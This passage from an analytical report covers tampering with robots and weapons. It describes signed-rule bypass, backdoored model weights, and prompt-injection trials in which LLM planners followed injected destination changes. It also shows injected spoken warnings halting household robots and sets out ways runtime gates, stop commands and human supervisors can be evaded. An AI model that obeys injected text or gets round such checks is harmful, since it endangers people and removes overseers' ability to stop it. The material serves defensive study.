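A thief with the private key can sign a limit of 4 metres per second as version 9, and the robot will accept it. Start-up checks and attestation will also pass if they rely on the same key. Cofer and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in HACMS. They assumed that an authorised user could order anything, including a crash, and saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over that user's identity. Once the owner discovers the theft, every machine needs a new public key, and a machine that is out of contact cannot receive one.

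A malicious insider can change the rules using access they already have. Requiring signatures from two people makes this harder, provided the second person examines the file. Checking a one-line speed limit takes seconds, but the second signer may well approve a robot constitution as long as a novel without reading it. Approving files unread also lets through honest mistakes, such as a no-go area that an engineer drew around the wrong corridor.

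A signature protects software only from the moment of signing, so software corrupted earlier passes every later signature check. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) demonstrated what such malicious code can do in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. With technical support from the manufacturer, they put dormant malware into a laser scanner and activated it remotely on a military ground vehicle running its normal software. The vehicle made emergency stops, abandoned its mission and drove into an obstacle that the malware had hidden. The malware falsified sensor data and did not change the vehicle's rules, but a supplier could hide altered rules in the same way. Hallyburton and Pajic add that sensors often lack secure boot and that signatures commonly leave out calibration and configuration data.

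The researchers did not smuggle the malware through a real supply chain, so their experiment is better evidence of the damage such an attack could do than of its likelihood. The experiment also shows a limit of separation. The HACMS helicopter could fly safely with a malicious camera because its flight did not depend on the camera. But the ground vehicle relied on its scanner to find obstacles, so confining the scanner's software to a partition would not have prevented the crash.

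A signed AI model can also hide a backdoor. If a supplier signs poisoned weights, their hash will match on every robot that loads them. Once someone finds the backdoor, the owner can use the hash to identify every machine with the same weights.

Rules that a model generates during operation are even harder to protect this way. No engineer could have reviewed or signed RoboGuard's faulty oven constraint in advance, because it didn't exist yet. The robot could sign such a rule as soon as the model wrote it, but the signature would show only where the rule came from.

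## Checking actions when the rules cannot be trusted

An attacker who has stolen a signing key or backdoored the model gets past every check on stored rules. Some defences are therefore designed for cases where the planner or its rules are already corrupt, and put a barrier between the proposed action and the motors. The barrier may be a physical property of the machine or a runtime gate, which is an independent check that every action must pass just before the machine carries it out.

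### Physical limits

The intruder in the hospital example wanted to raise the robot's speed limit from 1 to 4 metres per second. If the robot weighs 40 kg, its kinetic energy, E = ½mv², would rise from 20 joules to 320. But if the builder had geared the motors so that the robot could go no faster than 1.5 metres per second, its energy could not exceed 45 joules, whatever speed limit the file contained. A clutch that slips under load similarly limits an arm's force.

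An intruder can edit a force limit in a settings file, but needs tools and physical access to the machine to change a gear or clutch.

Sinha and colleagues argue that hardware limits what safety software can achieve, and that soft materials and mechanically safe designs reduce the harm when control fails. But they point out that limits on collisions and force address only some of the ways a household robot can hurt people. A slow, gentle robot can still hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a heater.

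Physical limits also restrict legitimate work. A hospital robot geared to move slowly enough for the wards would also be slow in an empty basement, and a robot that can lift a patient is strong enough to injure one. A small fuel tank can limit how far a weapon strays, but the weapon still needs enough energy to do harm.

### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody fully trusts. A decision module chooses between that controller and a much simpler backup safety controller, which engineers have verified. Engineers first used the design mainly for controllers too complicated to verify. *S3A* (2012) applied it to complex controllers infected with malware.

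The decision module needs the set of recoverable states, R, from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that R takes the machine's inertia into account. A robot moving at full speed 10 cm from a wall has not yet broken any safety rule, but it can no longer brake in time.

If x is the machine's present state, u the proposed command and T the time until the next check, the switching condition is

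allow u if next(x, u, T) ∈ R; otherwise switch to the safety controller

where ∈ means "is in". In other words, the module asks whether the safety controller could still cope after one more interval under the complex controller, a test that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also describes.

Take a robot driving straight at an obstacle at its top speed v of 3 metres per second. It brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared, and the module checks it every 0.1 seconds. Braking takes v²/(2a) = 2.25 metres, and the robot covers another 0.3 metres before the next check. The module therefore switches if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

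d < vT + v²/(2a) = 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres

At 2.6 metres, the module lets the complex controller continue. At the next check the distance is 2.3 metres, so the safety controller brakes and the robot stops 5 cm short of the obstacle. The calculation does not depend on why the complex controller was heading for the obstacle, so it works equally well against a software fault, a backdoor or a malicious instruction.

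The speed and timing match those of a real rover, which a neural network drove along a corridor in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). The network ran in a partition with internet access, while the safety controller and monitor ran in one without it. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. The rover avoided a wall when they drove it forward at nearly full speed, and it triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds when they threw a cardboard box in its path.

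They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which raised its maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover finished the course, with the safety controller slowing it where it came too close to the walls. But the researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and had justified this partly by the normal speed limit, which the attack removed. One successful run at 2 metres per second is weak evidence that the side zones would be large enough at 3.

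Larger zones would be safer but would make the robot slower. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this slowdown by calculating safe regions in advance for several safety controllers, then combining them to suit the robot's present situation. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, so the checking itself hardly slows the robot. Calculating R beforehand is the difficult part, and it becomes much harder for machines with many moving parts.

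The guarantee also fails if an intruder controls the decision module or the safety controller. Putting both on a separate chip, as *S3A* describes, helps against malware in the main computer, but not against the compromised laser scanner that Hallyburton and Pajic tested, because the decision module would calculate with a false distance.

Simplex has another gap, which better hardware cannot close. It would not stop a robot that carries medicine to the wrong room at a sensible speed, because the robot stays within R all the way there.

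### Safe missions that nobody authorised

*AuthGuard-R* (September 2026) presents a defence against this kind of diversion. The defence treats the language model that plans the robot's actions as untrusted. The model can suggest how to do a job but cannot change what the job is.

Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits, and an expiry time. If the request is ambiguous, for example because "the office" could mean several rooms, the operator has to clarify it. The operator then confirms the mission and signs it digitally.

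While the robot works, other software converts each action the planner proposes into a standard form. It labels each value with its origin, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a microphone or the robot's memory. The label does not show whether the value is true. The policy specifies which origins may influence which fields. For example, a trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change the destination.

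Two gates check the result:

execute = authorised(action, mission, state, time) ∧ safe(action, state)

where ∧ again means "and". The authorisation gate compares the action with the signed mission, and the safety gate looks for physical dangers such as a collision.

In the designers' example, a hospital robot must take a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the route. If the robot would arrive at 14:10, the checks give the following results.

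| What the gates check | Signed mission or safety rule | New plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The signed package | The same package | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Origin of the destination | Operator or supervisor | Camera | Fail |
| Physical safety | No collision or excessive speed | Clear route at normal speed | Pass |

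A safety gate alone would let the robot go to Station 103, but with both gates it has to stop or ask for instructions. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103, which makes the trip acceptable. The defence therefore doesn't depend on knowing whether the notice is genuine.

The design also protects against some attacks on the signed mission. The gate keeps a record of completed missions so that nobody can run one again, and it rejects a mission signed for a different robot. Riskier actions can require approval from more than one person. Every decision goes into a log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected if a trusted outside service holds a copy of the latest hash. Nagaraja and colleagues had found no such record in the robot system they modelled.

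### What the 240 trials measured

The designers first wrote eleven unauthorised actions that broke no safety rule, along with seven legitimate ones. On its own, the safety gate accepted all eighteen. With both gates, the system rejected the eleven unauthorised actions and accepted the seven legitimate ones.

They then tested two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials. Each trial included text from an untrusted source that was meant to change the destination, the object, the permitted area or some other part of the mission. The wording came from fixed templates in half the trials. In the rest, a second copy of the model rewrote it in response to the planner's answers. The table shows how often the planner followed the change.

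| Planner | Fixed templates | Adaptive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The difference between the planners is a good argument for the design, because replacing one model with the other would greatly change how often the planner complied, but not what the gate allowed.

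The perfect score mainly shows that the program works as designed. The gate compares values by fixed rules, so once the software has correctly recorded "Station 103", the gate will reject it every time. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work, particularly for a household robot whose owner cannot list every object it may need to touch.

The designers call the evaluation preliminary, and it used no robot or full simulator. Their security proofs assume that nobody has compromised the gate, its clock, the signing keys or the robot's estimate of its state. If that estimate places the robot at Station 101 when it is actually at Station 103, the gate will approve the delivery at Station 103.

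### What to do after a rejection

When a gate blocks an action, the machine is still in the middle of whatever it was doing, and the safest response depends on the machine.

| Response | Robot in a corridor | Drone in flight | Car on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually safe, unless it blocks an exit | It falls, or hovers until the battery runs low | Traffic may hit it from behind |
| Return | Safe if the way back is clear | Needs enough battery and a correct position | It cannot turn round, so it needs a safe place to pull over |
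| Continue under reduced powers | Drive slowly and lift nothing | Fly a simple route and release no load | Slow down gradually and take the next exit |

A quadcopter that cut its motors 50 metres up would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

For a car, the danger comes from other drivers. Suppose a car stops in its lane beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 metres per second, sees it from 80 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the cars collide at about 22 metres per second, or nearly 80 km/h. The stopped car's controller would have recorded a successful emergency stop. A sound definition of R for a car therefore has to include traffic, and the safety controller must be able to move the car to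 a place where it can safely stand still.

A system may need more than one backup plan. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) combines two backup controllers with different guarantees, so the car can use the less ambitious one when the conditions for the other no longer hold. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that keep calculating a safe path and can revert to the latest one at any time. An aircraft can then follow the stored path instead of stopping, as long as that path remains safe.

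Returning home has a weakness, because the home position is also a stored rule. An intruder who changed it could trigger a rejection and make the drone fly to the new position. A false position signal could have a similar effect without changing the rule, which is roughly what the Iranian engineer claimed about the RQ-170.

*AuthGuard-R* proposes a short list of emergency actions that the owner authorises in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position or calling for help. Every other action fails closed, so the robot does not take it if the gate is unavailable. The paper warns against letting a controller carry out the planner's raw commands because the gate has crashed.

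Some systems can also refuse part of a task. RuleGraph, which Taheri and colleagues compared with RoboGuard, looks for a plan that completes only the legitimate steps. In the example of the open oven, it refuses to leave the oven on but still puts the oven mitt on the counter. Its task success rate on 97 long instructions was 83.5%. Refusing only part of a task is more useful than refusing all of it, but a language model must judge which steps depend on each other. For example, a robot that turned on a cooker and then refused the step that used it would have to turn the cooker off.

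### Stopping a robot with false alarms

A gate that blocks too readily can help an attacker by stopping the robot from doing its job. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a small language model trained to judge written descriptions of actions and send a simulated robot arm to a safe pose if the risk seemed too high. On the test descriptions, the model wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable actions, or about 22%, and missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about 33%. The descriptions came from a general collection of moral judgements, so the error rates might be different for robot tasks. A corrupted planner could presumably also describe a harmful action in harmless terms. RuleGraph guards against this by withholding the planner's explanations from the component that judges its plans.

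An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the speech transcript of a simulated household robot. The attack required no access to the model and no dangerous request. The robot stopped because stopping is normally the right response to a warning.

Giving different warnings worked better than repeating one. Three different warnings stopped the robot in 98.3% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 80% when the same warning came three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, as a sensible person might. Warnings that the models could check using the camera, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked.

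They then tried seven versions of the system prompt, including one that told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. The table compares that version with the ordinary prompt on the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts cases in which the robot raised a false alert or merely acknowledged the warning instead of doing its task.

| Model | Stopped, ordinary prompt | Stopped, told to distrust audio | Any disruption, told to distrust audio |
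|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 10% | 98% |

Qwen often lost a turn by replying that it would ignore the warning. The attack did not cause all of these lost turns, since Qwen also stalled in many trials without false warnings. Worse, the same prompt was supposed to protect people, but it left all four models responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

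None of the seven prompts preserved both safety and normal work. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, such as voice authentication before the speech becomes text, but did not test any. A temperature sensor on the motor would indicate overheating more reliably than a spoken claim. But authentication can't be required for every command, because a stranger whose hand is caught in a robot arm should be able to stop the arm.

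*AuthGuard-R* doesn't solve this either. Its labels would prevent an overheard warning from changing the mission, but if the planner proposed a stop in response to the warning, both gates would probably accept the stop as an authorised emergency action. None of the six kinds of attack in the 240 trials tested this.

Keeping each stop short can limit the damage. Suppose an attacker triggers 12 false alarms an hour, spaced evenly. If a person has to release the robot each time and takes five minutes to arrive, the robot does no work. If it stops for ten seconds, checks its sensors and resumes when they show no danger, it loses two minutes an hour. But resuming safely depends on those sensors, so a short stop would be a poor choice for hazards they cannot detect.

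### The rules inside the gate

Using a gate means trusting the gate's rules instead of the planner's. During an early test of *AuthGuard-R*, the planner proposed returning to base, which the robot was supposed to do only when its battery was low. The gate was working correctly and nobody had attacked it, but the designers had left that condition out of the mission policy, so it accepted the action. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

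An attacker might cause such a mistake on purpose. The software that writes the structured mission may use a language model to suggest its contents, and text injected into that model's input could put the wrong room in the mission before the operator signs it. The operator's review is then the main defence. A permission that is too broad may be harder to spot than a wrong room, because the intended delivery still works.

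This problem is worse for gates such as RoboGuard, whose rules a model writes during operation, because no person reviews each rule. A gate with fixed rules at least gives reviewers something small to examine. The core of *AuthGuard-R* is about 1,800 lines of code, and the braking test above fits on one line.

But even that line contains a number that an attacker could change. Suppose someone raises the braking rate stored in the decision module from 2 to 4 metres per second squared without changing the brakes. The module then calculates half the true braking distance and does not switch to the safety controller until the obstacle is about 1.4 metres away. The safety controller brakes as hard as it can, but the robot still hits the obstacle at about 1.8 metres per second. Signatures and secure boot can stop an outsider from making that change, but not an engineer with the authority to set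 the number.

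## How human supervision changes the risk

When a gate's own rules are wrong, the remaining safeguard is a person who notices what the machine is doing and stops it. How much harm that person can prevent depends largely on how much time they have. A supervisor who takes three minutes to react can limit the harm from a slow delivery robot, but not from a gun that fires all its ammunition in one minute.

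### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, bases an argument on this delay. He defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a human operator can correct it. It grows with the danger of the task, the machine's speed and range, the ammunition it carries, and the time until someone intervenes. He assumes that the weapon normally works well and obeys the laws of war. The weapon could make fewer mistakes than a person and still be more dangerous, because it can repeat a mistake if nobody intervenes.

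He compares four weapons that attack radars, and supposes that the targeting software they share starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit a friendly radar only if one happens to be in its narrow field of view. The Harpy, a drone that dives into its target, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to go wrong, but it can destroy only one radar. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out. If the same drone had to radio an image of each target to a person and wait for approval, its potential damage would fall to about that of the HARM. An intruder could cause any of these four outcomes with the same edit to the software.

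Identical machines can also fail together, because a software flaw is normally present in every copy. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way. His point applies even more strongly to tampering than to accidents, because an intruder can choose to make all the machines fail at the same moment. For instance, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a lawnmower whose message server could send commands to 267 robots.

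### Counting wrongful actions

The effect of supervision is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are an illustration and come from neither a real weapon nor Scharre's paper. Suppose an intruder has changed the rules of n machines so that every action they take is wrongful. Each machine takes r actions a minute, has enough ammunition for M actions, and continues for t minutes until someone stops it. Then

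wrongful actions = n × min(M, r × t)

where min means the smaller of the two values. With r = 6 and M = 100, the results are as follows.

| Supervision | One machine | Twenty machines |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each action for 2.5 minutes and rejects 90% of the wrong ones | 1.5 | 30 |
| A supervisor stops the machine after 2.5 minutes | 15 | 300 |
| Nobody intervenes for an hour | 100 | 2,000 |

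In the first row, each machine proposes 15 wrong actions and the person lets one in ten through.

A supervisor with a stop button helps only while the machine has ammunition left. These machines run out after 16 minutes and 40 seconds, so a supervisor who took longer than that to react would make no difference. A launcher with four missiles would run out in 40 seconds. An exploding drone can attack only once, so a supervisor who waits to see a wrong attack is always too late to stop it. To prevent one, someone has to approve the target beforehand or abort the dive.

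The figure of 300 also holds only if one command stops all twenty machines or each has its own supervisor. If one person instead has to stop them one at a time, at 2.5 minutes each, the first machine takes 15 wrongful actions, the second 30 and the sixth 90, while the other fourteen use up all their ammunition. The total is then 1,715, not much better than leaving the fleet unattended.

Human approval has a different drawback, which is that it requires either many reviewers or machines that wait. Twenty machines that each propose six actions a minute need 120 decisions a minute. Waiting slows an intruder's attacks and legitimate ones equally.

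The formula suits rule substitution better than random rule injection, because random values would make only some of the actions wrong and their erratic effects would probably reduce t.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The 90% rejection rate is the most generous assumption in the table. Two accidents with the American Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this assumption can fail.

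On 24 March, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The friend-or-foe system should have prevented an attack, but it worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The battery was in a mode that required human approval, but the operator accepted the software's identification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

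After this, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired immediately. The operator either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten. The missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why it had homed in on that aircraft.

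Nobody had tampered with either battery, but the second accident is relevant to tampering because the mode is also a rule, and it determines whether a human is in the loop. An intruder could switch a weapon from approval to automatic fire without changing its target profile, and the crew might not learn of the change until the weapon fired.

Scharre nevertheless sees the accidents as partial evidence for human control. The crews did not prevent the mistaken shots, but they quickly regained control and stopped further ones. A fully autonomous Patriot might well have repeated the first mistake. In training, Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. The day after the Tornado's loss, another battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar.

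The Patriot's error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per encounter. Two of its 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the system had millions of chances to make such a mistake. Scharre warns that a weapon that attacks a friend in only one of every 10,000 encounters would still do so hundreds of times in a large campaign.

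### Automation bias

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though it contradicted their training and the accurate gauges.

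A reviewer who approved 65% of wrong actions would let through nearly ten of the 15 in the example, instead of 1.5. The 65% figure comes from students in a simulator, where mistakes kill nobody, so it does not predict how often trained missile crews would approve wrong actions with a real weapon. The experiment does show that a person may approve a machine's wrong suggestion even with accurate information on the screen.

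More recent reports describe the same problem in war. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an American strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error. These allegations don't show how much time or information the reviewers had.

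People do sometimes catch such errors. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve many more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a bomb by its camera towards a supposed radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

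Petrov and the bomber crew each had an independent reason to doubt the system's conclusion. The Patriot operator seems to have relied mainly on the system's label. If that difference was decisive, a weapon should show its reviewer the original image and the surroundings as well as the label "tank". This wouldn't help if the intruder also controlled the display, as Stuxnet did when it showed operators normal readings.

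### What a supervisor can see

The operator of a distant weapon sees it only through an interface. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the operator uses this interface both to watch the weapon and to stop it. An intruder who compromises the interface can therefore interfere with the operator's ability to notice a problem and to correct it. Designers can add displays that explain how the AI reached its conclusions, but Puscas warns that these bring complications and can weaken human control. An operator who has seen many false alarms may also trust the weapon too little and override it when it is working correctly.

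Aerospace research has found that more autonomy can sometimes substantially increase a human supervisor's workload while reducing their understanding of what the system is doing, according to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). UNIDIR concludes that teaming people with machines would not be enough on its own to prevent accidents.

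The 2.5 minutes in the example may therefore be optimistic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators needed eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, partly because a repair tag covered its indicator light. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. The machine in the example would take 48 wrongful actions in eight minutes, and would run out of ammunition long before two hours and 20 minutes had passed. But a weapon's supervisor has an easier job in one respect, because they can stop the weapon on suspicion alone, whereas the operators had to find the fault to keep the reactor cool.

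A supervisor may also be watching information that doesn't reveal tampering. If a status screen shows only battery, position and shots fired, a weapon could appear to be working normally while it attacks ambulances instead of tanks.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when time is short. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, with the help of AI systems. Many people would have worked on those targets in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Scharre notes that a person and a chess program together can beat the program alone, but that in fast games with 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors.

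ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, goes further, claiming that supervision "on the loop" collapses under realistic conditions. It argues that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed lead supervisors to approve everything. This describes the Patriot operator who approved the attack on the Tornado, but crews halted their batteries afterwards, so "collapses" seems too strong for a weapon that its operators can physically reach.

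### The control link

Remote supervision needs a radio link, which can carry an intruder's orders as well as a stop command. Autonomy makes those orders easier to write. Defense One's 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that someone who hijacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to reproduce the pilot's controls to fly it. With an autonomous weapon, the intruder only has to change the high-level guidance, which the weapon then carries out on its own. An intruder might keep a crewed fighter on the ground, but would struggle to fly it with a pilot in the cockpit.

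A jammer can cut the supervisor off from the weapon without breaking into any system. Another stored rule then determines what the weapon does, and Scharre distinguishes three settings for that rule.

| Setting | What the weapon may do after losing contact | What an enemy gains by jamming it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attack only targets that a person has already approved | It cannot react to new targets or shoot back |
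| Fail-dangerous | The same, plus limited force in self-defence | An enemy may provoke it into firing |
| Fail-deadly | Choose and attack new targets | The owner can no longer stop it |

The last setting is the most useful to an intruder who has already replaced the target profile, because the weapon can behave normally while its supervisor is watching, and the supervisor can't stop it once the jamming starts. If the weapon has a fail-safe setting, the intruder has to change that setting as well.

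Something like a fail-deadly rule may already be in use. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the ten drones in the attack Kokhanovskyy described had lost their communications link and then relied on onboard AI to find targets. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones meant to attack a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports a theory in the Latvian military that the drones locked onto the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of Russian jamming. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Neither explanation involves altered rules, but in both, nobody corrected the drones in time.

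An owner could remove the link, as the Russian makers of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently did. Scharre considers this a strange way to protect a weapon from hackers, because they could still get in other ways and could then do far more harm.

By the rough figures in the earlier example, a successful intrusion causes 15 wrongful actions on the supervised machine and 100 on the unattended one. Cutting the link would therefore reduce the expected harm only if it prevented more than 85% of successful intrusions. That assumes the stop command always works. If half of the intruders could also block it, the supervised machine's average would rise to 57.5 wrongful actions per successful intrusion, and the threshold would fall to 42.5%. The case for a link therefore depends on how hard it is for an intruder to block the stop command.

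A separate stop mechanism makes it harder for an intruder to prevent people from stopping a weapon. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons of 2016 were on ships, bases and vehicles with people on board. Their controls used wires instead of radio, and the crew could physically disable the weapon. A software "kill switch" on a distant drone needs a working link and software that still responds to the command. Engineers could put the receiver for the stop command on a separate chip that cuts power to the firing circuit, so that an intruder in the main computer could not block it. A jammer could still block the command, but if the weapon needed a regular signal to stay armed, jamming would disarm it.

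Removing the link also doesn't keep the rules secret. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that researchers found unencrypted data on a computing module from the Russian drones, including code showing which kinds of object the system could recognise and attack.

### Three degrees of involvement compared

| | A person approves each action | A person watches and can stop the machine | Nobody can intervene in time |
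|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to intruders | Forged approvals, or a false picture of the target | Forged or blocked stop commands, or a false status display | Suppliers, maintenance and mission loading; also any radio receiver the machine still has |
| Detection | Before the action, if the reviewer questions the machine's advice | Usually after the first wrong action | After the mission, if the evidence survives |
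| Correction | The reviewer refuses | Seconds to minutes, if the command gets through | None until the task ends or the ammunition runs out |
| Harm by one machine in the example | 1.5 wrongful actions | 15 | 100 |
| Harm if the safeguard fails | 15 if the reviewer approves everything for 2.5 minutes | 100 if the stop command never arrives | 100 |

In practice, a machine can belong in a different column from the one its data sheet suggests. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel. An attentive driver can correct it at low speed, but an inattentive driver at motorway speed has only the illusion of control. The second Patriot battery moved from the first column towards the third because its operator had overlooked a setting.

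### The case for removing the human

Armed forces have two good reasons to want less supervision. First, a large salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each interception. By 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire without waiting for approval. Second, a drone that needs permission to attack is useless if the enemy jams its communications. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

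In Britain, ministers also cited competition. In May 2026, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove that human when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Westminster Brief's *autonomous weapons systems* records that a defence review had already made a similar point about competitors' ethical standards. In February, the Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) had called for evidence on how to simplify the rules for such systems, partly to speed up delivery and innovation.

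Carns said his view was consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In 2024, Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined these as weapons without such involvement. The phrase "human involvement" does not mention approval, so a government could apply it to a supervisor with a stop button, or perhaps to a commander who only chooses the search area.

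In his paper, Scharre accepts that human approval can be too slow for missile defence, where the weapon attacks objects and its crew is close enough to switch it off. He doubts that this applies to weapons that attack people on foot, who can't run far in the time approval takes. To counter jamming, he suggests short-range links that resist interference and carry just enough data for someone in a nearby vehicle to approve a target. A person can also approve a fixed target before the drone loses contact. These remedies suit expensive aircraft better than cheap drones launched by the hundred, and approval in advance doesn't help with targets that appear later.

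The argument from competition is weaker when applied to tampering. An enemy's willingness to use unsupervised weapons does not make Britain's own weapons harder to alter. A technically capable enemy is also the most likely to tamper with them, and would gain the most if nobody could stop the altered weapons.

Other critics want more safeguards around the weapons rather than a fixed rule about human approval. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and transparency, as Britain is due to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They also describe worries in Westminster about "kill switches" and dependence on American technology. A switch that disables weapons remotely could limit the damage from tampering, but it could also leave Britain disarmed if someone else controlled it. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment bans removing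 humans from targeting decisions, but that removing them could strain the laws on responsibility and civilian protection.

Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence is more critical. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), he argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he also objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Such records would help to detect tampering, because if nobody watches a weapon during its mission, a count of the people and objects it hit may be the first sign that someone has changed its rules.

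By December 2026, the British government had not publicly dropped its requirement for human involvement. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* quotes defence minister Luke Pollard as telling Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to soldiers and operate where an enemy contests access.

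If Britain builds weapons that let a commander remove the human "when required", each one will need a setting for this, like the Patriot's automatic mode. An intruder who changed that setting would remove the main check on every other altered rule. A physical switch on the weapon would prevent remote intruders from changing the setting, but it would also prevent a commander from changing it after launch. The crew would also have to keep the switch in the right position, which the staff at the Saudi petrochemical plant failed to do with their key switches.

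## Legal duties to protect machines from tampering

From 20 January 2027, if a new machine sold in the European Union has operating modes that need different safety measures, it must have a mode selector that locks in each position. The manufacturer may instead restrict some functions to certain operators, for example with a login. No treaty requires anything similar for a weapon's automatic mode. European law gives the makers of civilian robots fairly detailed duties to prevent tampering, but the protection of weapons depends mostly on internal policy, voluntary principles and general laws of war that do not mention hacking.

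### The Machinery Regulation

The selector requirement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and lists the safety requirements a machine must meet before its manufacturer may sell it in the EU.

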